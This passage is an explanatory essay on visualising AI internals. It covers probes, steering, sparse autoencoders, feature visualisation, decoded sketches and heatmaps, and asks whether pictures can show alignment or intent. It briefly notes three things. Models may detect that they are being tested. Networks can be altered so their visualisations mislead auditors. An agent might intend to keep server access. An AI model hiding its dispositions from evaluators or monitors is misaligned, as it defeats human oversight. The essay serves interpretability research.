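# Visualising the internals of AI models: whether pictures can show alignment, context or intent

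## What is inside a model and what a picture of it would have to show

Visualising the internals of an AI model means turning the numbers it computes into pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, lists a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman among the early examples. Elman followed the states of a small network from word to word, using a statistical method that reduces many numbers to a few. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus looked inside an image classifier and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Researchers have since visualised model internals with generated images, heatmaps, maps, wiring diagrams and charts, and a chatbot will now draw a picture of itself on request.

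The central question is whether a picture of a model's internals can show that the model is aligned (that it tends to act as the people responsible for it intend), what context it used, or what it intends. A picture that seems to show one of these may reflect structure in the model, or an interpretation that came from the picture's maker, the method used to make it, or the viewer.

### Weights and activations

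A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The result depends on the weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that training starts from random weights, has the network predict the next word trillions of times, and adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the right answer slightly more likely. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the same ones are used in every conversation.

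Activations are the numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output, so they change with the input. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process any one token. It has 61 layers, or rounds of processing, and its internal vectors are 7,168 numbers long. Even one such vector per layer amounts to about 437,000 activations per token, and 437 million for a thousand-token prompt. Smaller models have shorter vectors, ranging from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers in the seven open models that *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers.

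Just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room, a list of 7,168 numbers fixes a point in a space of 7,168 dimensions. Nobody can imagine that space, but distance and angle work the same way there, so two activations can be close together or far apart. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the running list, called the residual stream. Much of what researchers visualise comes from it.

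Anyone who has the model's files can inspect all of this, but in Quanta's words, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation."

### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single position in the list, called a neuron, and this sometimes works. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time.

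Most neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, instead of its own neuron. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that some representations don't lie along straight lines.

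A direction is a vector, and simple arithmetic measures an activation along it. In two dimensions, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This number, called the projection, is how far the activation extends along that direction. In a real model the sum has thousands of terms, but the result is still a single number.

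A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input or the upcoming output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no satisfying formal definition of the term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons as coordinates that come with the architecture, and features as hypotheses about variables the model uses. Researchers disagree over whether such interpretations are discovered or constructed.

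One way researchers find directions is with a linear probe. They collect activations from inputs whose property they already know, say a thousand true sentences and a thousand false ones, and train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. If it then sorts new sentences correctly, the property is readable from the activations, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues warn that in a space with so many dimensions, some linear map may well pick out a simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network ignores. The property may also have been readable from the data before the network processed it. Counts of which words occur together, for example, already contain rough directions for gender and for countries and their capitals. One safeguard is to replace the network's processing with a random function. If a probe reads the property just as well from the random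 version, its success can't be attributed to the network's processing.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher changes the activation along that direction and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Radford's group held the review neuron at zero and got negative text, then held it at one and got positive text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies the same idea to character traits. The researchers compared activations from responses that showed a trait, such as insincere flattery, with those from responses that did not, and took the difference as the trait's direction. When they added the flattery direction to the model's activations, the model began to flatter.

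Probes and trait directions need somebody to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a handful of active features from a very large set, then rebuilds the activation from that handful. For an activation *h*, feature strengths *z* and a rebuilt activation *D*(*z*), training makes this quantity small:

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

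The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The resulting features are numbered but unnamed. People or other models name each one from the texts that activate it most.

Sharkey and colleagues give two reasons for caution. When researchers replaced the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had missed a good deal of the information in the activations. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one, so two pictures of the same model can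 show different features even when both are made in good faith.

### Four stages between a number and a conclusion

To make a picture of a model's internals, someone measures part of the model, reduces the measurement, and gives the result a visual encoding (a rule that turns numbers into length, colour, position or shape). A viewer then interprets the picture. An invented example shows how much these steps can affect what the viewer concludes.

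A chatbot has commented on a user's business plan, and a researcher wants to display how much flattery was active inside the model. The reply has ten tokens. The projection onto the flattery direction is 6.0 at the first token and 0.5 at each of the other nine, and the researcher averages all ten to get 1.05. A program draws this average as a bar on a scale from 0 to 10, about a tenth of full height. The user sees a short bar and concludes that the answer contained little flattery.

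Suppose the flattering examples used to find the direction were full of exclamation marks and the plain ones had none. The 6.0 would then measure exclamation marks instead of flattery. The chart would accurately show the wrong quantity, and no amount of care in later steps would fix that.

Even if the direction was sound, averaging hides the spike at the first token, which ten separate bars would have shown. That spike may have shaped everything after it.

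A bar chart can mislead even when its numbers are correct. If one reply scores 1.05 and another 1.01, and the axis starts at 1.0 instead of 0, the first bar is five times as tall as the second, although the scores differ by about four per cent.

A viewer can also misread an accurate chart. Suppose the business plan was for a company that sells written compliments. The activations would contain flattery because that was the plan's subject, but a user might wrongly take the bar as a sign that the model was trying to flatter them.

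McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020), in *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, studied this kind of failure in ordinary charts, using a very similar sequence of stages: curating, wrangling, visualising and reading. They define a mirage as a chart that appears to support a message at a glance but doesn't on a closer look. In their plot of world energy use by year, the total across countries plunged in 2012, while the average shot up. Both changes came from missing data: most countries had no figures for 2012, and the ones that did were heavy users in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. McNutt and colleagues also found that an error can have no effect until a later choice makes it misleading, as when a histogram hides missing values that a dot plot would show.

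Someone who knows a little about energy would be suspicious of that chart. Hardly anyone knows what flattery should look like in a model's twentieth layer, so few readers can check a picture of activations against what they already know, the way they can with most charts.

### Three sources of imagery

Only pictures computed from a model's internals go through all four stages. A typical example is the diagram in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), where boxes stand for groups of features inside a Qwen-3 model and arrows for the influence of one group on another. Software computed the features and the arrows, but the researchers grouped similar features and wrote the labels by hand after looking at the texts that activated those features.

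A picture that a model draws when asked is an output, like any other reply. The model's activations caused it, but that doesn't mean it shows them, and nobody measured them to make it. The picture could still carry information about the model's internal states if models had some access to those states. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence of such access: models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have planted in their activations, but in one study they predicted how much randomness was set for their own word choice no better than they predicted it for other models.

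Illustrations made by people explain networks in general or express a view of them. Quanta Magazine promises to explain neural networks with "a map, a cat and a few thousand dimensions" in *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025). An explanatory drawing like this succeeds if it teaches the principle correctly. It does not record any particular model's state, and it misleads only when someone thinks it does.

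### Context, intent and alignment in checkable terms

Context is the model's input: the question, the conversation so far, any documents and the operator's instructions. People usually want to know which parts of it affected the output, and they can test this by deleting a passage, running the model again and comparing the results. If a restaurant recommendation changes when the line about a peanut allergy is removed, the model used that line. The test is imperfect, since deleting one of two mentions of the allergy may change nothing, but it requires only the input and output, both of which people can read.

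Intent is harder to show, because the claim concerns a state inside the model and what that state causes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for agents generally. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she wouldn't water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

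That test can use behaviour alone. A picture of internals needs something inside the model to depict, so the working definition of intent here is an internal representation of a future outcome that shapes what the model does now. Hanna and Ameisen offer a way to check for this with single words. They count a model as planning a word if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to produce it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is planning *accountant* should write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 models, they found that features for *accountant* were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' errors. Cases that called for "a", the more common article, hardly changed.

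Predicting the later word from the activations would not have shown that the model was planning. A model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many steps ahead, but it plans nothing. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction between encoding evidence, which shows that information is present, and causal evidence, which shows that the model uses it. Most pictures of activations provide only encoding evidence. Intent in this sense also doesn't imply desire or awareness, and choosing a grammatical article is very different from plotting against a user.

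Alignment is a model's disposition to act, across situations, as the people responsible for it intend. A checkable claim about alignment must name the situations, the standard of conduct and how often the model must meet it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the strictest version, in which a system must satisfy the condition on every possible input. A single violation refutes such a claim, and no finite number of good cases can establish it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even a looser claim is hard to verify when a model can detect that it is being tested, because the same good behaviour is then consistent with several different dispositions.

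An activation belongs to one input, so it cannot contain a disposition, which is a tendency across thousands of situations. The weights determine how the model responds to every input, so they must contain the disposition, but nobody can read it off 1.6 trillion numbers. Finding a direction for a trait once and measuring it on every input may not solve this. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different representation depending on the character the model was playing, and that the differences affected both probes and steering. A measure calibrated on the default assistant may therefore become inaccurate just when the model stops behaving like that assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises the further possibility that a disposition is spread so widely that no single feature captures it.

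### Faithfulness and legibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a picture reflects what the model computes, and legibility is the degree to which viewers draw the intended conclusion from it. A picture can have one without the other. One activation printed as 7,168 grey squares, each shaded according to its number, is about as faithful as a picture can be, but viewers would learn nothing useful by looking at it. If a random number generator moved the needle on a dial marked "honesty", with green on the right and red on the left, everyone would read the dial the same way even though it reflected nothing about the model.

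Research on explanations has an older and nearly identical distinction, between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people. It gives the hypothetical example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case here, worse than the grey squares, which would not persuade the judge of anything.

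Researchers can easily measure a picture's legibility by showing it to people and asking what they conclude. They can't test its faithfulness directly because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly, and different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A designer who improves a picture by asking viewers whether it is clear will therefore make it clearer, but may unknowingly make it less faithful.

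## Images generated from a network's internal state

Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which take in pixels and output a label such as "cat" or "airplane". The raw image is usually unreadable, so researchers add constraints of their own to make it readable. Making the image legible therefore raises a question about how faithful it is to the network, because some of what a viewer recognises comes from the constraints.

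### How the method works

Feature visualisation adjusts an image while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training changes the weights. The researcher picks a target, such as a neuron, a direction or the output for one class. The software starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network and records the target's activation. It then uses calculus to work out, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts all the pixels to increase the activation and repeats the process with the new image for hundreds of steps.

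As a formula, the method searches for the image

*x*\* = argmax over *x* of [ *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) ]

Here *x* is the image, *a*(*x*) is the target's activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ is the penalty's weight. If the target is a direction instead of a neuron, *a*(*x*) is the projection of the activations onto that direction.

The choice of target affects how informative the image is. In *Feature Visualization*, the article behind the standard version of the method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly targeted a channel, which is one pattern detector applied at every position in the image. For a whole class such as "cat", they found it better to maximise the network's raw score for the class than its final probability. The easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which produces an image that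 shows little about cats.

A researcher could instead search a collection of photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most. Olah and colleagues argue that generated images have an advantage because they separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to accompany it. A photograph of a dog, for example, may show eyes, grass and a lead as well as fur. However, the procedure for generating images usually returns a single extreme example. One neuron's image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When the researchers generated several images and added a reward for differences between them, some of the new ones had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. The reward for differences can also put unrelated objects, such as eyes, into the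 pictures.

### What the penalty contributes

Without any penalty, the method produces dense, meaningless noise to which the network responds strongly. Olah and colleagues call this "a kind of neural network optical illusion" and link it to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person barely notices but a network mislabels them. The noise scores very well on the formula because it produces a high activation, but people reject it because they can't read it and because such patterns don't occur in photographs.

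A toy example shows how much the penalty can change the image. Suppose an image has only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a neuron's activation is the difference *d* between them, so that it detects an edge. With no penalty, the best image is a white pixel beside a black one. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, a common way to suppress noise, changes the quantity to maximise to *d* − λ*d*², and the best difference becomes 1/(2λ). At λ = 1 it is 0.5, and at λ = 5 it is 0.1, which gives two nearly identical greys. The neuron is the same edge detector in each case, but the last image hardly contains an edge. Olah and colleagues note that real penalties of this type also discourage legitimate edges along with the noise.

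DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google introduced in *Inceptionism* (2015), made such images famous. Its best-known pictures start from a photograph instead of noise, and the software strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to in it. Animals appeared in clouds because the network had learned mainly from pictures of animals. The same group also generated images of single classes from noise, with a constraint that neighbouring pixels should be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included muscular arms. The constraint only made the picture smoother, so the arms came from the network, which had evidently learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells. Anyone could check that explanation against the training photographs.

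Later researchers tried a range of constraints. Some blur the image between steps. Others shift, rotate or rescale it slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive the change can build up. The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images that makes the result look more like a photograph. Olah and colleagues arrange these constraints on a spectrum. Weakly constrained images are less connected to how the network works in real use, while strongly constrained ones look realistic but may mislead, because a viewer can't easily tell what came from the network and what came from the prior.

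In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) used DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that compresses any image into 384 numbers. Jensen took a photograph of an alpine landscape and generated a new image whose numbers, treated as a vector, pointed in the same direction as the photograph's. The pipeline included random crops, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and an untrained network that drew the image. The result clearly showed mountains, snow and a lake, but its colours and contrast were harsher than the original's, and some objects were misplaced or duplicated. Jensen attributes much of this to the pipeline and advises readers to discount it.

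A small colour image, 224 pixels on each side, consists of 150,528 numbers. Jensen's target supplies 384, and a single neuron's activation supplies one. A vast number of different images therefore fit the same target, and the starting noise, the constraints and the drawing method have to determine the rest. Jensen generated four images for each of several photographs, and the four differed. Details that vary between runs can't be required by the target, but details that recur are harder to interpret, because the harsh colours recurred too.

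### Image generators and pictures of abstract concepts

With an image generator, the software adjusts the generator's input, *z*, instead of the pixels. The generator turns *z* into an image, *G*(*z*), so the quantity to maximise becomes *a*(*G*(*z*)) minus a penalty on *z*. This limits the results to images the generator can produce. If the generator learned from photographs of faces and the target neuron responds to brickwork, the method will return the face that activates the neuron most strongly.

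In *Hypericons for Interpretability* (2023), Delfina Sol Martinez Pandiani and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise abstract concepts such as comfort, danger and freedom in works of art. They then combined feature visualisation with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to produce pictures they call hypericons. A viewer can recognise things in these pictures, which would be difficult with unconstrained images for the same concepts.

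At least three sources contribute to a hypericon of danger. People decided which artworks counted as dangerous, the classifier learned some visual regularity in those artworks, and Stable Diffusion supplied its own stock of plausible scenes. If the picture contains flames, the classifier may respond to flames, or it may respond only to red and orange shapes that Stable Diffusion then completed as fire. A researcher could test this by showing the classifier photographs of flames and abstract paintings in the same colours. They could also repeat the process with a different generator and see whether the flames remain. Without such tests, the improvement in legibility is little evidence that the picture is faithful to the classifier.

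### Whether the network treats these images like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a way to check generated images against the network itself. They reasoned that if a generated picture of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes photographs of cats. They generated images for units in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each of those units stands for one known class, so it is clear what its image should depict.

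Geirhos and colleagues fed the generated images back into the network and compared the activations at every layer with those from photographs. They used a rank correlation, which measures whether a layer's units fall in a similar order, from weakest to strongest activation, for two inputs. They scaled the result so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In many of those layers, the generated cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third, and they point out that similar late activations can still arise along different paths through the network.

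Geirhos and colleagues accept that a generated image's lack of natural background or lighting could explain some mismatch in the early layers, which respond to simple features. They reject this explanation for the middle and later layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects, because a generated picture of a cat ought to share those features with real cats. The finding concerns one network and its final units, for which the right answer is known, so it is weaker evidence about images of neurons in the middle of a network.

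They also proved a theorem. Treat a unit as a function *f* that assigns an activation to every possible image. An ideal feature visualisation reveals the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two values. From these, a viewer tries to predict the activation for a new image. Somebody who ignores both pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the two values will never be wrong by more than

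(*f*max − *f*min) / 2

According to the theorem, no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit and any method, another unit has exactly the same two pictures and a worst error at least this large. This holds for neural networks in general and even for some much simpler functions. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image falls nearer the maximum or the minimum. They fall short for the same reason that knowing the location and height of a landscape's highest peak doesn't tell you the shape of the rest. A guarantee is possible only when the viewer already knows a great deal about the function, for instance that it is a straight line with a single input.

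A theorem about guarantees covers the worst case, and a typical neuron may be far more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using the images to form hypotheses, but not to confirm them, and always together with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its ordinary behaviour barely changes, and they advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on the method.

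### Whether the images help people predict activations

Judy Borowski and colleagues tested ordinary viewers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images for one part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs activated that part strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time. In some trials the reference images were generated with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs that strongly activated the same part.

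Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with generated images, so these images are informative. With photographs, which were intended only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and were faster and more confident. Photographs helped both experts and lay people more than generated images did, even when participants saw only one reference image (73 per cent against 65). This may be partly because they look more like the photographs in the question. That similarity is a practical advantage, since viewers usually want to know how a network responds to natural images.

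The test did not rule out that generated images are better at isolating causes. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues examined this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They covered a square patch of a photograph in one of two places and asked participants which patch would change a neuron's activation more. Someone who knows that the neuron responds to dogs' heads should choose the patch over the head. Participants with no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time, which is above chance. Generated images raised this to 68 per cent, only slightly more than the 66 to 67 per cent for the alternatives, which included photographs from the dataset.

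| Question put to participants | No references | Generated images | Natural photographs or other alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two photographs activates this part strongly? | chance: 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Which covered patch changes the activation more? | 60% | 68% | 66–67% |

A larger study by Zimmermann and colleagues, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), collected more than 130,000 responses on nine vision models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and the latest seemed harder.

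### The case that neurons were readable all along

Generated images also helped to convince researchers that single neurons are a poor unit of study. In 2017, Olah and colleagues published images of cats, foxes and cars generated from a single neuron in GoogLeNet. They concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. The neuron became a standard example of polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to apparently unrelated things. Superposition became the usual explanation for polysemanticity.

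*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, argues that the field misread the images from 2017. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and had earlier helped to establish the view he now rejects. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now believes that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have in common. This can be tested, since a bare V should activate the neuron and a cat with that outline hidden should not.

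Cammarata reinterprets a second famous case in the same way. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing the car in a hidden combination that later neurons would read out. He now reports that no later neuron reads it.

Cammarata blames the incoherence of GoogLeNet's late layers on ordinary faults in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he and his colleagues first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later architectural improvements but the same network size and training data, he now finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. He reports that neurons in smaller networks cover broader categories, so that a small network has one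 neuron for cars where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect a smaller network to pack unrelated things together instead.

The essay extends the argument to language models. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, are much higher. They treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent disorder to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role extends step by step from what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting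 the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so the first and last patterns look unrelated without the middle step.

Cammarata cautions that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation still counts, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. Whether each neuron has one job or several is partly a matter of definition. Errors in the measuring tool can also make the figure too low. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. When he inspected smaller sets more closely and counted only strong activations, the share without arbitrary mixtures was nearer 97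 per cent. He presents both figures as rough guides.

The result for the modified vision model seems to conflict with the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that newer architectures had not made vision models easier to interpret. But the two used different standards. Zimmermann's participants had to predict activations from a few reference images, whereas Cammarata investigates a neuron at length with better tools and then judges whether it makes sense. Running the prediction test on his modified network would show whether its neurons also make sense to people who did not build the tools.

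### Replies to the optimistic case

Several researchers objected within days. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture, and he thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

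*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, provides more systematic evidence. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Given only that description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Models could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

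Such passages are the textual counterpart of feature visualisation, and the theorem about extremes applies to them too, so the strongest input doesn't determine the neuron's other responses. Tigges and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their 2.9 per cent figure suggests that weak activations contribute little. If so, a description of the strong ones covers most of what matters. How far this holds depends on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Showing every neuron needed for one token in the largest Gemma model would therefore take hundreds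 of thousands of pictures, even if each one were clear.

Whether a neuron seems to do one job also depends on whether a researcher examines its inputs or its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of a Gospel. Those inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, but it also exposes a limit of feature visualisation, which generates an input without showing how the neuron affects the output.

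testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, returns to the reason for such research: models behave in unexpected ways in new situations, and researchers hope to anticipate this. All the percentages above describe neurons on particular collections of text. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text may do something else in the rare situations that matter most for safety, and an average over ordinary text would hardly register it.

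### Sketches decoded from a model's hidden states

Multimodal models, which handle both text and images, have internal states that encode visual information. A separate network, called a decoder, can learn to turn those states into pictures. This is more direct than searching for an extreme input. The picture shows the model's state during a particular task, so it can change as the model works.

*Latent Sketchpad* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives models such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL a component that produces visual states while they reason in text. These states feed into the reasoning that follows, and a pretrained decoder renders them as sketches people can view. The researchers tested the system on mazes, where the sketches can show a route taking shape. The models reasoned about as well with the component as without it, or better.

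A maze is a good test because a viewer can compare the sketched route with the moves the model then makes. If they match, the sketch is consistent with a plan, but the model could also have settled the route in its text and based the sketch on that. To show that the visual state matters, a researcher would have to steer the model by altering that state, so that the decoded route turns left instead of right, and check whether the moves change too.

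The decoder raises the same difficulty as an image generator. Because it has learned to draw tidy sketches, it may draw a clear line from an ambiguous state. These states also differ from most of a model's activations, because the added component learned to produce states that look like encoded images. They are more like a drawing the model makes for itself than a scan of everything it computes, and the model could reason about something that never appears in them.

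### Properties that have no appearance

These methods work best when the property is visible. A viewer can compare a generated image of fur, wheels or arches with real examples and design a test, as Olah and colleagues did with the photographs that included a spoon. Generated images also provide some information about context. Jensen's reconstructed landscape showed that 384 numbers had preserved the mountains, the snow and the lake, but not their exact arrangement. This is evidence of what the model retained from its input, but a reconstruction can't show whether the model used the lake to reach a particular answer.

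Intent is harder to show in a picture. The maze is a favourable exception, because a planned route has a shape that a sketch can show before the model makes the moves. Most outcomes that worry people have no such shape. If an AI agent intended to keep its access to a server, the decoder could draw a server, a padlock or a hand on a key. Each would be an illustration that somebody had chosen, and the sentence "keep access to the server" would convey the intent more exactly.

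Feature visualisation needs a number *a*(*x*) that the software can raise by changing the input. Alignment is a disposition across all inputs, so it is unclear what number would represent it. A researcher could instead use a direction that seems to track honesty and generate the image that activates it most. The result might be noise or, with a generator, a handshake or a courtroom oath, but it would only show an input that activates the direction. A hypericon of danger has the same limitation. It depicts what a classifier associates with dangerous scenes, so a safe classifier could also produce a terrifying image.

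## Heatmaps of the context a model used

A heatmap shows the model's input with each part coloured according to a score. The parts can be words, sentences or passages of a text, or pixels or patches of a photograph, in which case researchers call the heatmap a saliency map. A strong colour should mean that the part affected the model's output, but whether it does depends on how the software computes the score.

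### Three ways to compute the colours

A gradient map uses the same calculation as feature visualisation, but it leaves the image unchanged and shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. For a word, the software calculates a gradient for each of the numbers that represent the word inside the model, then adds up the sizes of those gradients.

The removal method deletes each word or patch in turn and colours it by how much the output changes. This takes an extra run of the model for each word or patch.

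An attention map needs no extra runs because it displays numbers the model already computes. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every available token a weight, then uses these weights, which add up to 1, to average the tokens' information. The map shades each token by its weight.

Even a tiny model can produce conflicting heatmaps. Suppose it has two inputs and computes

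*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Let each of the two inputs stand for one mention of a peanut allergy in a prompt (1 if present, 0 if absent), and an output of 1 mean the model avoids recommending peanuts. The prompt contains both mentions, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1.

The gradient map is (0, 0). Lowering *x*₁ from 1 to 0.99 lowers the sum from 2 to 1.99, which is still above the cap, so the output doesn't change. Removing each mention in turn also gives (0, 0), because the other one is enough to keep the output at 1.

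A third calculation removes the inputs one after another until none is left, and credits each input with the drop in output that its removal causes. If *x*₁ goes first, the output stays at 1, and removing *x*₂ then takes it to 0, so *x*₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, *x*₁ gets it. The average over both orders, known as the Shapley value, is (0.5, 0.5). A popular method called Integrated Gradients gives the same result. It averages the gradients along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second.

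All three maps are correct. Slightly changing one mention has no effect, removing one mention has no effect, and the two mentions contribute equally to the difference between having both and having neither. But a viewer sees either a blank map or two lit inputs. Deleting both mentions would change the recommendation, so a blank map wrongly suggests that the model ignored the allergy.

### Maps that survive the loss of everything a network learned

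In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps over images depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, working back from the output towards the input. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that explained its decisions should no longer have resembled the original.

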